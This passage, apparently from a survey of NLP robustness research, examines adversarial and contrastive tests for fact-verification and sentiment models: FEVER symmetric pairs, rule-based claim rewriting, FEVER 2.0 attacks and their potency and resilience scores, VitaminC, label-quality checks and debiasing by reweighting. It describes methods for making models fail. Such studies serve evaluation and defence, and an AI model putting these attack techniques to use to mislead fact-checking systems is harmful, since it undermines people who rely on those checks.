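The second column covers all of the 956 pairs except the originals. The paper calls the column "generated", as do the notes that accompany the data, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset* (2019). The notes assign a separate ID suffix to each of the three new pairs in a quadruple. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, list BERT's 58.3% as a score on 717 pairs, which is three times 239. The column can't cover only the 239 hand-written pairs, because no whole number of correct answers out of 239 rounds to 58.7%.

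Schuster and colleagues picked the original pairs at random from those that NSMN already got right, because they wanted to measure the fall in accuracy on the new pairs. NSMN's accuracy therefore fell from 100% on the 239 originals to 58.7% on the new pairs, not from 81.8%. It would have scored 33.3% on the new pairs if it had ignored the evidence, so it must have used the evidence in many cases. On all 956 pairs, including the originals, NSMN scores about 69%, compared with 50% for any claim-only model.

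Choosing originals this way made the test harder for models that rely on claims. A claim-only model that got 81.8% of the originals right would score 39.4% on the new pairs, six points more than a model that got every original right. But more of the originals are refuted than supported, so a model that always answered "supported" would score 52.9% on the 717 new pairs, only three to six points below the three trained models. The differences between those models mean little. When Schuster and colleagues trained BERT with five random seeds, it averaged 57.46%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

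Schmaltz and Beam's BERT-based model scored 60.8% on the 717 pairs. It scored 81.6% when the claim was new but the evidence original, and 50.4% when the evidence was new, which suggests that the errors came largely from the new evidence. A model whose answers stayed the same when the evidence changed would score much worse than chance, because its mostly correct answers for the original evidence would be wrong for the new. So although Schmaltz and Beam call 50.4% essentially no better than chance, their model's answers seem to have changed with the evidence in many pairs but not in many others.

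Some of the new evidence may be hard for reasons other than the claim-only shortcut. Schmaltz and Beam point out that a rewritten sentence can change the type of its subject, for example from a television show to a music album, which conflicts with what BERT learned from Wikipedia during pretraining. They also suspect that editing single sentences makes them sound less like Wikipedia.

A second version of the data has 1,420 pairs, 708 for development and 712 for testing. Schmaltz and Beam report that it includes some of the unmodified originals. They also report that their model scored 70.8% on its test set, ten points higher than on the first version. The sizes of both sets are multiples of four, which is consistent with complete quadruples. If the quadruples are complete, a claim-only model scores 50% on the second version but may score as little as 33.3% on the first, so results on the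 two are not comparable.

Later papers do not always use the versions in the same way. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) evaluates on both. *ProoFVer* (2021) describes all 1,420 pairs as counterfactual, and fine-tunes its model on the development part before testing it on the rest. This makes the test easier than the 2019 test of BERT, because the model has already been trained on pairs built the same way.

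### Shortcuts that survive the symmetry

Every claim and every piece of evidence appears equally often with both labels, so no feature of one text alone can predict the label. Such features include give-away phrases, odd wording by the people who wrote the new sentences, and whether the claim is true in reality. Features that depend on both texts, such as how many words they share, could still predict the label.

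In one quadruple, the two claims are that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor, and the two pieces of evidence differ in the same word. A model could get all four pairs right by answering "supported" if the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence, and "refuted" otherwise. The same rule, applied to language, works for a quadruple about whether Telemundo is an English-language or Spanish-language network.

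The rule fails on half of the Magic Johnson pairs. "Lakers" occurs in the original evidence, but this evidence refutes the claim that he did not play for them. A model could fix this by reversing its answer whenever the claim contains "not", and would then solve all three quadruples without understanding much about either sentence. A network could learn such a rule from training data. How often it would work on the other quadruples depends on how closely the writers followed the original wording.

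The set also tests only part of the task. It has no pairs with insufficient evidence, because Schuster and colleagues considered these easy to generate. Each pair has a single evidence sentence, but 16.82% of FEVER claims need more than one, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020).

### Rewriting the claims by program

Writing quadruples by hand is slow, and 239 of them are too few to train on. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, used a program instead. They wanted an example attack for FEVER 2.0, a second competition in which some teams built fact-checking systems and others tried to make them fail.

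Sixty-five rules rewrite claims that contain the most common two-word phrases in FEVER's training claims, such as "directed by" and "was born". Each rule pairs a pattern, such as "X is a Y", with a template for the new claim, such as "There exists a Y called X". The rules change the claim but keep its evidence, so nobody has to look for new evidence.

One example is the claim that *Bullitt* is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. The evidence refutes it, because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. A label-preserving rule rewords the claim as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is still false. A label-changing rule adds "not", which makes the claim true. A third group of rules combines rewording with negation. The rules matched 2,708 development claims and turned them into 29,495 new ones.

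The table shows how the rules affected an ESIM model that received the correct evidence. The scores are percent accuracy.

| Rules | Example template | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording only (23 rules) | "Y is the director of X" | 88.27 | 72.11 |
| Simple negation (19 rules) | "X was not an Y" | 88.65 | 57.93 |
| Rewording and negation (23 rules) | "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y" | 86.49 | 53.91 |

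As with reversed reviews, a model that ignored the negation would repeat its old answers and score at most about 11% to 14% on the negated claims. ESIM reacted to many negations, but its score also fell 16 points when only the wording changed, so some of its errors on the third group probably come from the unfamiliar phrasing.

These rules do not break the link between negation and the refuted label the way a quadruple does, because a negated true claim is still refuted, as the word "not" predicts. If the set has equal numbers of negated true and negated false claims, a model that answers "refuted" whenever a claim contains "not" gets half of them right.

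The labels can also be wrong. One rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born" and reverses the label. This works if the original claim is true, but if it is false because X was born somewhere else, the rule labels "X was never born" as supported. When Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 of the rewritten claims, 90% met the competition's guidelines, and most of the rest called a person "it".

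### Potency and resilience

An attack can look strong just because its examples are faulty. To correct for this, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), proposed two measures. The *potency* of an attack *a* is

Potency(a) = c_a · (1 / |S|) · Σ_s (1 − f(s, a)),

where *S* is the set of tested systems, f(s, a) is the score of system *s* on the attack's examples, and c_a is the share of those examples that are grammatical, correctly labeled and within the rules of the task. In other words, potency is the average loss of the systems multiplied by the share of good examples. The score *f* is usually the FEVER score, which counts an answer as correct only if the system also finds a complete set of evidence. Claims with insufficient evidence need only the right label.

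The *resilience* of a system is its average score over all attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce good examples:

Resilience(s) = Σ_a c_a · f(s, a) / Σ_a c_a.

Thorne and colleagues compared a slightly smaller set of 61 rules with two automatic methods on six systems. The first, SEARs, is a search-based attack that derives rewording rules from changes that flip a model's answer. The second swaps in words from WordNet, then translates the claim into another language and back. The researchers estimated the share of good examples from about 100 examples per attack. All figures are percentages.

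| Attack | Average loss | Good examples | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| None (original claims) | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, rules from the full development data | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| WordNet and translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The WordNet method caused the largest loss, but about two thirds of its examples were bad, so its potency was lower than that of the original claims. The original claims have a potency of 43.46% because the systems already made many mistakes on them, often by failing to find the evidence. The rules therefore add only 13 points. Potency is also only a rough correction for bad examples, because it scales down the loss over all examples instead of measuring the loss on the good ones alone.

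A system can score well on resilience by often answering "not enough information", which needs no evidence and is right for a third of the claims in a balanced set. The system with the highest resilience (58.66%) came from the team Papelo and had finished fourth in the first competition, behind NSMN, which had a resilience of 51.09%. In their earlier report, Thorne and Vlachos found that Papelo's system gave this answer to most of the rewritten claims. On claims that combined rewording and negation, where the answer is never right, the system's accuracy fell from 69.27% to 30.02%.

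In the competition, the rules were the weakest of the qualifying attacks. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports a potency of 49.68% for the rules and between 51.54% and 66.83% for the three qualifying teams. The most potent attack mostly used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages, and annotators then labeled the claims. The systems' FEVER scores on ordinary claims ranged from 27% to 68%, but none had a resilience above 38%. *DeSePtion* (2020) reports that the resulting dataset has 1,174 development claims and 1,180 test claims.

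One team used rules to disguise dates, such as changing "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005". This keeps the label but requires arithmetic, and the systems labeled only 34% of these claims correctly on average. Other attacks made the evidence harder to find. On nine paraphrased claims, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time, but none found the right evidence, so all had a FEVER score of zero. An attack can therefore have high potency even if the systems did not misread the claim.

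### Pairs from real Wikipedia revisions

Both kinds of test contain artificial text, either evidence that people made up or claims that a program rewrote. But Wikipedia's editors often revise facts in its articles, and Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used these revisions to build a much larger dataset, VitaminC, in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*.

They collected about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia articles. Most edits only improve the wording, so they used a BERT classifier to pick out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each one, other annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one with the opposite pattern. For example, when an editor updated the sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million,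 one claim was that it had sold fewer than 5 million and the other was that it had sold more.

The evidence in these 325,724 pairs is natural data, but annotators wrote the claims. For another 163,180 pairs, people edited the evidence for FEVER claims by hand, following the 2019 scheme. The annotators who wrote claims were told to avoid copying phrases and numbers from the evidence, to reduce the word-overlap shortcut that the quadruples may leave open. For example, "More than 5 million" shares no figure with either version of the Prius sentence. Claims in supported pairs still share slightly more two-word phrases with their evidence than claims in refuted pairs do, as in FEVER.

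The real revisions are not perfectly symmetric, because some edits add a fact without contradicting the old text. In those cases, the old sentence gives too little information to support or refute the claim. Every claim still has one sentence that supports it and one that does not. A claim-only model trained on this part of the data scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported".

The next table gives results, in percentages, for ALBERT-xlarge, a large version of ALBERT, the compact relative of BERT that did poorly on swapped antonyms. The last column shows how often the model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when given contrasting evidence.

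| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric test | VitaminC, hand-edited evidence | VitaminC, real revisions | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47 | 87.08 | 84.22 | 58.56 | 64.59 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.05 | 94.80 | 94.01 | 88.87 | 90.94 |

ALBERT's 87.08% on the symmetric test and BERT's 58.3% probably come from different versions of the test, so the gap between them may overstate the improvement. ALBERT's scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 712, the size of the second version's test set. If a quarter of those pairs are originals and ALBERT got every one right, it was right on about 83% of the new pairs, which is still a large improvement over BERT, with no special training.

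The model trained on FEVER alone handled hand-edited evidence well but did far worse on real revisions by Wikipedia's editors, where it beat the strategy of always answering "supported" by only about eight points. One reason may be that about half of the claims in this part concern quantities, compared with 9% in the hand-edited part, and models had already struggled with numbers in the inference tests. Another may be that the real revisions also have the third label.

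Training on VitaminC improved performance on every test of changed evidence and barely lowered it on FEVER. Part of the gain on the symmetric test was to be expected, because the hand-edited third of VitaminC follows the same scheme.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also tried a few items on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, with six examples in the prompt. When the evidence put the population of Beaverton, Oregon, at 86,205, GPT-3 rejected the claim that fewer than 90,000 people lived there. It answered "neither" when the claim said "approximately 86k", and accepted the claim only when it repeated the exact number. GPT-3 seems to have relied more on whether the claim and evidence shared a number than on what the sentences meant, a kind of shortcut that symmetry alone does not rule out.

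### Attacks written by language models

Recent research on fact-checking attacks still relies heavily on FEVER. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* compares attacks on FEVER claims by accuracy, potency, resilience and other measures. Most studies reported only a few of these measures, and some gave one combined figure for several attacks, so the comparison is too incomplete to show which attacks work best.

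*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses language models to create attacks by applying persuasion techniques to the test data of FEVER and FEVEROUS. FEVEROUS is a related dataset with longer claims, and its evidence includes tables and lists. The test data contains only true and false claims, with 3,333 of each for FEVER. The attacks don't change the training data, so a system fine-tuned on it can still learn that "did not" signals a false claim.

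Persuasive wording does not make a false claim true, so an attack of this kind should preserve the label. It can show that style affects a system's verdicts. But a system that relied on memorized facts instead of the evidence could be completely unaffected by the wording, and today's language models have memorized far more famous facts than BERT had. Detecting this requires evidence that contradicts what the model has memorized, such as the sentence saying that Magic Johnson played for the Giants.

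## Checking the generated labels and scoring the models

When a model fails a rewritten example, either the model's answer or the label may be wrong. People checked every label in some of these sets but only a sample in others. Two common ways of scoring the same answers can also give results that differ by 20 points or more.

### How people checked the labels

| Set | Items checked | Labels confirmed | Repairs |
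|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS, laptops | All 1,877, by two people | 93.9% | All rejected items |
| ARTS, restaurants | All 3,530, by two people | 95.2% | All rejected items |
| NLI antonym test | 100, by three people | 86% | None reported |
| NLI number test | 100, by three people | 91% | None reported |
| Symmetric evidence pairs | 285 of 956, by two people | 94% | None reported |

Xing and colleagues made the most thorough check. For each ARTS item, two native speakers judged whether the sentence was fluent and whether the aspects had the intended sentiment. They accepted about 92% of the items as fluent. The judges agreed on 91% to 96% of the items, depending on the question and the type of review. Xing and colleagues settled the disagreements, and the annotators then repaired every rejected sentence with the smallest possible edit.

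The acceptance rates describe ARTS before the repairs. They also slightly overstate how well the program did, because about a third of ARTS consists of unedited reviews. If the judges accepted all of those, they accepted the sentiment of only 91% of the rewritten laptop items and 93% of the rewritten restaurant items. The released set should be cleaner because of the repairs, but some faults remain, such as the sentence saying that 3D rendering "not slows it down considerably".

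Naik and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from the NLI antonym test. At least two of three annotators confirmed the contradiction label for 86% of them and found 87% grammatical. If the sample is representative, about 460 of the 3,295 pairs are not contradictions. Both percentages were higher for the number test, with 91% of labels confirmed and 92% of pairs grammatical.

Schuster and colleagues asked two people to label 30% of the symmetric pairs as supported, refuted or insufficient. Their answers matched the official labels in 94% of cases, and they reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2%. This check was stricter than the one for ARTS, where the judges knew the intended sentiment and may have accepted it in doubtful cases.

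Schuster and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is about 50%, so κ is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. The same statistic would be useless for the antonym test because every official label there is "contradiction". Annotators who chose that label at random 86% of the time would also reach 86% agreement, so κ would be zero.

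### Typical errors and a filter that did not help

Among the ARTS items that needed repair, Xing and colleagues mainly found wrong antonyms (about 2%), such as a laptop whose weight went from "light" to "dark", and negations that broke the grammar (about 1.1%). Wrong antonyms are more serious, because a "dark" weight is neither good nor bad, while a reader can usually guess what a clumsy negation means.

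Antonym swaps in inference pairs can fail to produce a contradiction even when the antonym is right. Naik and colleagues list several causes, including metaphors, statements about what someone believes and words like "may". For example, "The train may be early" does not contradict "The train may be late", since both can be true at once.

A language model might seem a good way to catch such errors automatically. *Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a sentence of N words,

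perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

so it is low when each word is likely given the words before it. Xing and colleagues considered using GPT-2's perplexity to choose between antonyms, but it was only 38.4% accurate on a random sample. They also found its output harder to interpret than a check on the part of speech, which they used instead. One likely problem is that perplexity rewards common words, and "dark" is a common word that often follows "is".

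Gui and colleagues kept GPT-2's perplexity as a filter in TextFlint and turned their human ratings of grammar and plausibility into a confidence score for each test result. Because the score is based on those ratings, a high score is not evidence that the labels are right.

### What wrong labels do to a score

If 14% of the labels in a test are wrong, as the sample suggests for the antonym pairs, a model that understood every sentence would score 86%, because its correct answers would count as mistakes on the mislabelled examples. A model could still score higher by always answering "contradiction", which would earn 100% because every antonym pair has that label.

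Correcting the labels can change a model's score by no more than the share of labels that are wrong. If *m* is the measured accuracy, *e* the share of wrong labels and *a* the true accuracy, then

m − e ≤ a ≤ m + e.

Wrong labels can't explain the worst results. The stacked encoder scored 74.2% on MultiNLI and 15.1% on the matched antonym pairs. With *e* at 14%, its true accuracy on those pairs was at most 29.1%. If the original labels were right, at least 45 of the 59 points it lost reflect a real drop in accuracy.

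Wrong labels also can't explain most of BERT's drop on the symmetric pairs. If all the labels that the annotators disputed belonged to the three new pairs in each quadruple, about 8% of the new labels would be wrong. Correcting them could raise BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to about 66%, still 20 points below its 86.2% on the original FEVER data.

Wrong labels matter more for strong models. In a task with two labels, a wrong label is simply the opposite of the right one, so a model matches it only by making a mistake. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the faulty labels, its measured accuracy is

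m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and the part of the drop that comes from the labels alone is

a − m = e(2a − 1).

A model that is truly 90% accurate both before and after an edit will score 78.8% on the edited items if the original labels are all correct and 14% of the new ones are wrong. It appears to have lost 11.2 points, although the edit did not affect it. A model that guesses would lose nothing. Wrong labels also multiply the differences between models by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 7.2.

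The original labels contain errors too, and these lower the score before the edit. Only the additional errors inflate the drop.

The figure of 14% is itself uncertain, because it comes from 100 pairs. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* items is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.86 × 0.14 / 100 ) ≈ 0.035.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 79% to 93%, so it is unclear whether a model that scores 85% on the antonym test has room to improve. Testing more models or adding more pairs would not help, because with 1,561 matched pairs the sampling error of a score near 86% is already under 2 points, about a quarter of the uncertainty about the labels. For the symmetric pairs, where the annotators checked 285 items, the interval is narrower, from about 91% to 97%.

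### Accuracy drop and relative drop

The simplest score for a rewritten set is the *accuracy drop*, the accuracy on the original items minus the accuracy on the rewritten ones. The *relative drop* divides this by the original accuracy:

relative drop = (a_original − a_rewritten) / a_original.

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank results differently. On average, the nine models that Xing and colleagues tested fell by more points on restaurant reviews than on laptop reviews (48.15 against 46.37), but their relative drop was larger on laptops (64.76% against 60.36%) because they started from a lower accuracy there.

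Scores from before and after an edit are comparable only if they cover the same items. RevNon, the rule that reverses the sentiment of the other aspects, applies to only 135 items in the laptop reviews. On those items, BERT-PT scored 93.33% before the edit and 83.70% after it. Its score on all the original laptop reviews was 78.53%, so using that as the baseline would make the drop look like an improvement.

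A model's score can also drop because the new items are harder for everyone. Gardner and colleagues checked this by testing themselves on four of their ten contrast sets. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, the researchers' score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model's fell from 70.5% to 55.4%. Harder or faulty questions probably caused some of the model's 15-point loss, but not BERT's loss on film reviews.

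### Scoring related examples as a group

Accuracy treats each item separately, so a model can earn half the points on a pair of opposite examples by giving the same answer twice. Group accuracy prevents this. For G groups of related examples,

group accuracy = (1/G) · Σ_g c_g,

where c_g is 1 if the model gets every example in group *g* right and 0 otherwise. When the group is a contrast set together with its original example, Gardner and colleagues call the score *contrast consistency*.

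Group accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on any one type of example that every group contains, and it is usually lower. The gap depends on how often a model's mistakes occur in the same groups. If the answers were independent, the chance of getting a whole group right would be the product of the individual chances. The table compares this product with the consistency Gardner and colleagues measured on four datasets. All but the second column are percentages, and the products are approximate where the groups vary in size.

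| Dataset | Edited versions per original | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited versions | Consistency if independent | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79 | 77.8 |
| UD English (grammatical analysis) | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 30 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 (sentences about photos) | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 27 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 17 | 59.0 |

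On BoolQ, the model's mistakes were concentrated in certain groups, so it got far more groups completely right than it would have if its mistakes had been independent. On UD English, the parser got fewer groups completely right than independent mistakes would have produced. The task is to identify which word a phrase belongs to, such as "with great urgency" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Replacing the phrase with "with local US commanders" changes the correct analysis, but the parser usually gave the same analysis for both sentences. It therefore got one right and the other wrong, which kept its accuracy moderate and its consistency low.

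The film reviews fit this pattern too. A consistency of 77.8% is about as low as the two accuracies allow, so BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. If every edit reversed the label, BERT must have given the same answer to both versions of about 22% of the reviews.

Xing and colleagues score models on ARTS as a whole with the *Aspect Robustness Score* (ARS), a form of group accuracy. A model earns a point only if it gets an original review and all its rewritten versions right. A model that ignores the edits can't get both an original and its target-reversed version right, so it can score only on the 172 of 638 laptop groups that have no reversed version, for a maximum of 27%. MemNet, which hardly reacted to changed opinion words, had an ARS of 16.93%.

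However, a low ARS does not show why a model scored poorly. BERT-Sent scored almost the same as MemNet (17.40%), but for a nearly opposite reason. It reacted to every opinion in the sentence, regardless of which aspect the opinion described. The scores for the separate rules are needed to distinguish the two causes.

The ARS is also much stricter than accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of four items right, and its answers are independent, it gets all four right only 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time. Its ARS would be 24 points below its accuracy even though the edits had no effect. Most ARTS groups have fewer than four members, because RevTgt and RevNon don't apply to every review. Of the 638 laptop groups, 172 have two members, 331 have three and 135 have four. With these sizes, the same model would have an ARS of about 73.5%.

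Xing and colleagues nevertheless subtract the ARS from ordinary accuracy to get their headline result, a fall of up to 69.73 points. The subtraction compares a score based on one answer per review with a score that requires two to four answers to all be right. The largest fall also comes from BERT-Sent, which is never given the aspect it is supposed to judge. On restaurant reviews, its accuracy was 80.62% and its ARS was 10.89%.

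A fairer comparison uses accuracy for both sets of reviews. BERT-Sent's average accuracy across the three rules, weighted by number of items, was about 41% on the rewritten restaurant reviews, compared with 85% on their originals. This 45-point fall is still very large.

For BERT-PT, the best model, the choice of score makes more of a difference:

| BERT-PT on laptop reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
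| RevTgt (accuracy) | 82.40 | 60.09 |
| RevNon (accuracy) | 93.33 | 83.70 |
| AddDiff (accuracy) | 78.53 | 75.71 |
| All rewritten items (accuracy) | 81.6 | 70.7 |
| Headline comparison (accuracy, then ARS) | 78.53 | 53.29 |

The ARS of 53.29% is lower than the accuracy for any single rule because different reviews fail under different rules. The headline comparison shows a fall of 25 points, but accuracy falls by 11 points on average, mostly because of RevTgt. The ARS is still useful for comparing models on the same groups.

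Wrong labels lower group scores more than scores on individual items, because a single wrong label makes a perfect model fail the whole group. If 6% of labels were wrong and the errors were spread at random, a perfect model would get only 0.94⁴, or about 78%, of four-member groups right. Repairing the rejected items was therefore especially important for ARTS.

Later work has continued to compare group scores with ordinary ones. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested Flan-T5-11B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, on eight of Gardner and colleagues' ten datasets and one other. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the originals for all nine, and was high only on film reviews. Part of that gap arises because consistency counts a group as correct only if every answer in it is correct. A better sign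 of remaining weakness is that consistency on BoolQ and on DROP, a dataset of questions that need calculation, had not clearly improved since 2020, although accuracy had.

Even perfect consistency would not prove that a model uses the right words. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a fault but not rule one out, because nobody can write every possible variation of an example.

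### When language models write the edits or judge the labels

Language models can make edits that an antonym list can't, but the correct label is harder to predict. *FLUKE* describes a two-stage check of edits written by GPT-4o. In the first stage, crowd workers judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change and whether the text was still fluent. They kept 93% of the edits that made the style casual, but only 73% of the negations and 50% of the edits that changed how a word is formed, such as "killed" to "assassinated".

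In the second stage, other workers labeled the remaining texts without seeing the original labels. Negating a film review changed its sentiment in only 53% of cases. A rule that reversed the label after every negation would have mislabeled nearly half of these reviews, even though people had already approved the edits. The rule might work better for plain "not", because *FLUKE* also covers weaker forms such as "seldom" and double negatives such as "not unafraid". The two stages cost €7,233 for four tasks, with about 1,700 edited texts in each.

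To save that expense, researchers often use a language model to judge the labels as well. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check five search-based attacks that are meant to preserve the label. On samples of 100 MultiNLI pairs, three of the attacks changed the correct answer about 40% of the time on average, according to GPT-4's labels, and a fourth did so more often. For news articles sorted by topic, where a single word matters less, the range was 11% to 32%.

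Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's judgments were wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. If it was equally likely to miss a changed label and to report a false one, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 33% to 38%. Even after this correction, many of the attacks' apparent successes were correct answers to a changed question.

Other judges may be much less reliable. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models rewrite texts to change their labels and compared the verdicts of various judge models with those of 90 people. They measured the *label flip rate*, the share of rewritten texts whose new label differs from the original. Even the best judges' flip rates differed from people's by 22.78 points on average.

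The judges mostly counted too many flips on sentences from film reviews and always counted too few on SNLI pairs. For one set of film-review edits by Llama3-70B, people found that 42% had changed the sentiment, but the same model, judging its own edits, reported 86%. On SNLI pairs, the judges reported flip rates between 38% and 86%, while people reported 100% for every set of edits.

A perfect score for five models and two rewriting methods is suspicious, but the human annotators may have been wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that keywords inserted by the models swayed the annotators, who would then have been using the kind of shortcut these tests are meant to expose. The human figures are also imprecise, because each comes from 45 texts, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points for a rate near 50%. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.55).

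The judges whose flip rates were closest to the human ones came from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits, and were not fine-tuned on the dataset. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models were among the most accurate on the ordinary test items, but their flip rates were often the furthest from the human ones. Systems such as CAVE-ABSA may have the same problem, because they use a trained classifier to decide which rewritten reviews to keep.

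Matching flip rates would not be enough to make a judge trustworthy. A judge and a group of people could both find that 60% of the labels had changed but disagree about which ones. In a three-label task, they could also agree that a label had changed from entailment but disagree about whether it was now neutral or contradiction. The disagreement over individual labels could therefore be larger than the 22.78-point gap.

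## Training on transformed or reweighted data

A better score on a rewritten test is harder to interpret once developers have trained the model with that test in mind. The model may have become better at the task, or it may have learned regularities that the rewriting rule leaves in its examples. Developers can also keep the original text and change how much each example counts in training. A better score is then ambiguous in a similar way, because the model may have learned to use the evidence or only to rely less on one particular cue.

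### Rewritten reviews and collected reviews

Xing and colleagues tried two ways of training models to do better on ARTS. The first was *adversarial training*, in which they applied their three rules to the SemEval training reviews and added the results to the originals. The second was training on MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment), a dataset of restaurant reviews from the same source as SemEval's. Every MAMS sentence has at least two aspects with different sentiments, so a model can't do well by judging the sentence as a whole.

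The table gives the Aspect Robustness Score, the group score for ARTS, on restaurant reviews, in percent.

| Model | SemEval only | MAMS | SemEval plus rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Sent (not given the aspect) | 10.89 | 12.95 | 45.80 |
| MemNet | 21.52 | 24.02 | 37.95 |
| BERT | 54.82 | 62.77 | 74.82 |
| BERT-PT | 59.29 | 62.77 | 74.64 |

Adversarial training raised BERT's score by 20 points, while training on MAMS raised it by 8. Xing and colleagues suggest that their rules cover every possible change to the other aspects, whereas collected reviews may not. But the same program generated both the training reviews and the test, so the training reviews have the same patterns as the test reviews.

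The results for BERT-Sent suggest that these habits matter a lot. The model never receives the aspect, so it can't have learned to match opinions with aspects, yet adversarial training raised its score on laptop reviews from 17.40% to 53.92%. That is slightly above the score of BERT-PT without adversarial training (53.29%).

It could, for example, have learned where AddDiff puts its phrases. A model that ignores a string of complaints after a final "but" will get many of these items right. MAMS has no such pattern, and training on it raised BERT-Sent's score by only 2 points. BERT's gain from MAMS, though smaller, is therefore better evidence that it learned to separate the aspects. Xing and colleagues don't report how adversarial training affected accuracy on the original reviews.

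Rewritten training data may help most when a model can easily detect the rewriting. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) gave texts random labels and then added one kind of noise, such as typos or doubled punctuation, only to texts with one of the two labels. A model could predict these labels only by recognizing the noise. Across four models and eight kinds of noise, the more easily a model learned to recognize the noise, the more accuracy it lost when tested on that noise without having trained on it, and the more it gained from training on noisy examples. These edits are cruder than the ARTS rules, but the same pattern could hold for any rule that leaves a recognizable trace.

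### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to write. Instead, they gave more weight to the FEVER claims that go against the usual pattern, such as claims that contain "did not" but are supported. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each training example *i* a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive.
2. For each phrase wⱼ and label *c*, calculate the label's share of the total weight of the claims containing that phrase:

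   bⱼᶜ = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over claims with wⱼ and label c / Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all claims with wⱼ.

   If all the α values were zero, this would be the conditional probability p(c | wⱼ).
3. Choose the α values that minimize

   Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖.

The first term is small when no phrase favors one label. The second term keeps the extra weights small, and λ sets the balance between the two.
4. Train the model as usual, but multiply each example's loss L (the error that training reduces) by its weight, so the total is Σᵢ (1 + αᵢ) L(xᵢ, yᵢ).

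Suppose a phrase occurs in 80 refuted claims, 10 supported claims and 10 claims with insufficient evidence. If each supported or insufficient-evidence claim gets a weight of 8, every label has a total weight of 80 and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Real claims contain several phrases, so the weights have to be a compromise. Even so, reweighting reduced the refuted label's share of the total weight from 83% to 35% for claims containing "did not", and from 90% to 33% for those containing "yet to".

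Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER pairs from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained about as much (55.9% to 59.3%) but lost more (80.8% to 76.0%). Schuster and colleagues explain that the shortcut still works on FEVER's development data, so a model that uses it less scores lower there.

The gain seems real, since when Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with and without reweighting, its average accuracy on the same version of the symmetric test rose from 57.9% to 61.7%, while its FEVER accuracy barely changed (85.8% to 85.5%). But 3 or 4 points is a small gain given that reweighting had almost removed the link between the most predictive phrases and the label. BERT may have used other cues in the claims, or many of its errors may have been unrelated to the claims' wording.

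### Product of experts

Another method makes these adjustments during training. A *product of experts* combines the main model with a claim-only model by multiplying their probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

p_k = b_k · m_k / Σⱼ bⱼ · mⱼ,

where b_k is the claim-only model's probability for label *k* and m_k is the main model's. Training reduces the error of the combined prediction, and developers then discard the claim-only model and use the main model by itself.

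Suppose a claim contains "did not". The claim-only model strongly favors "refuted", while the main model, which also sees the evidence, leans toward "supported".

| | Refuted | Supported | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
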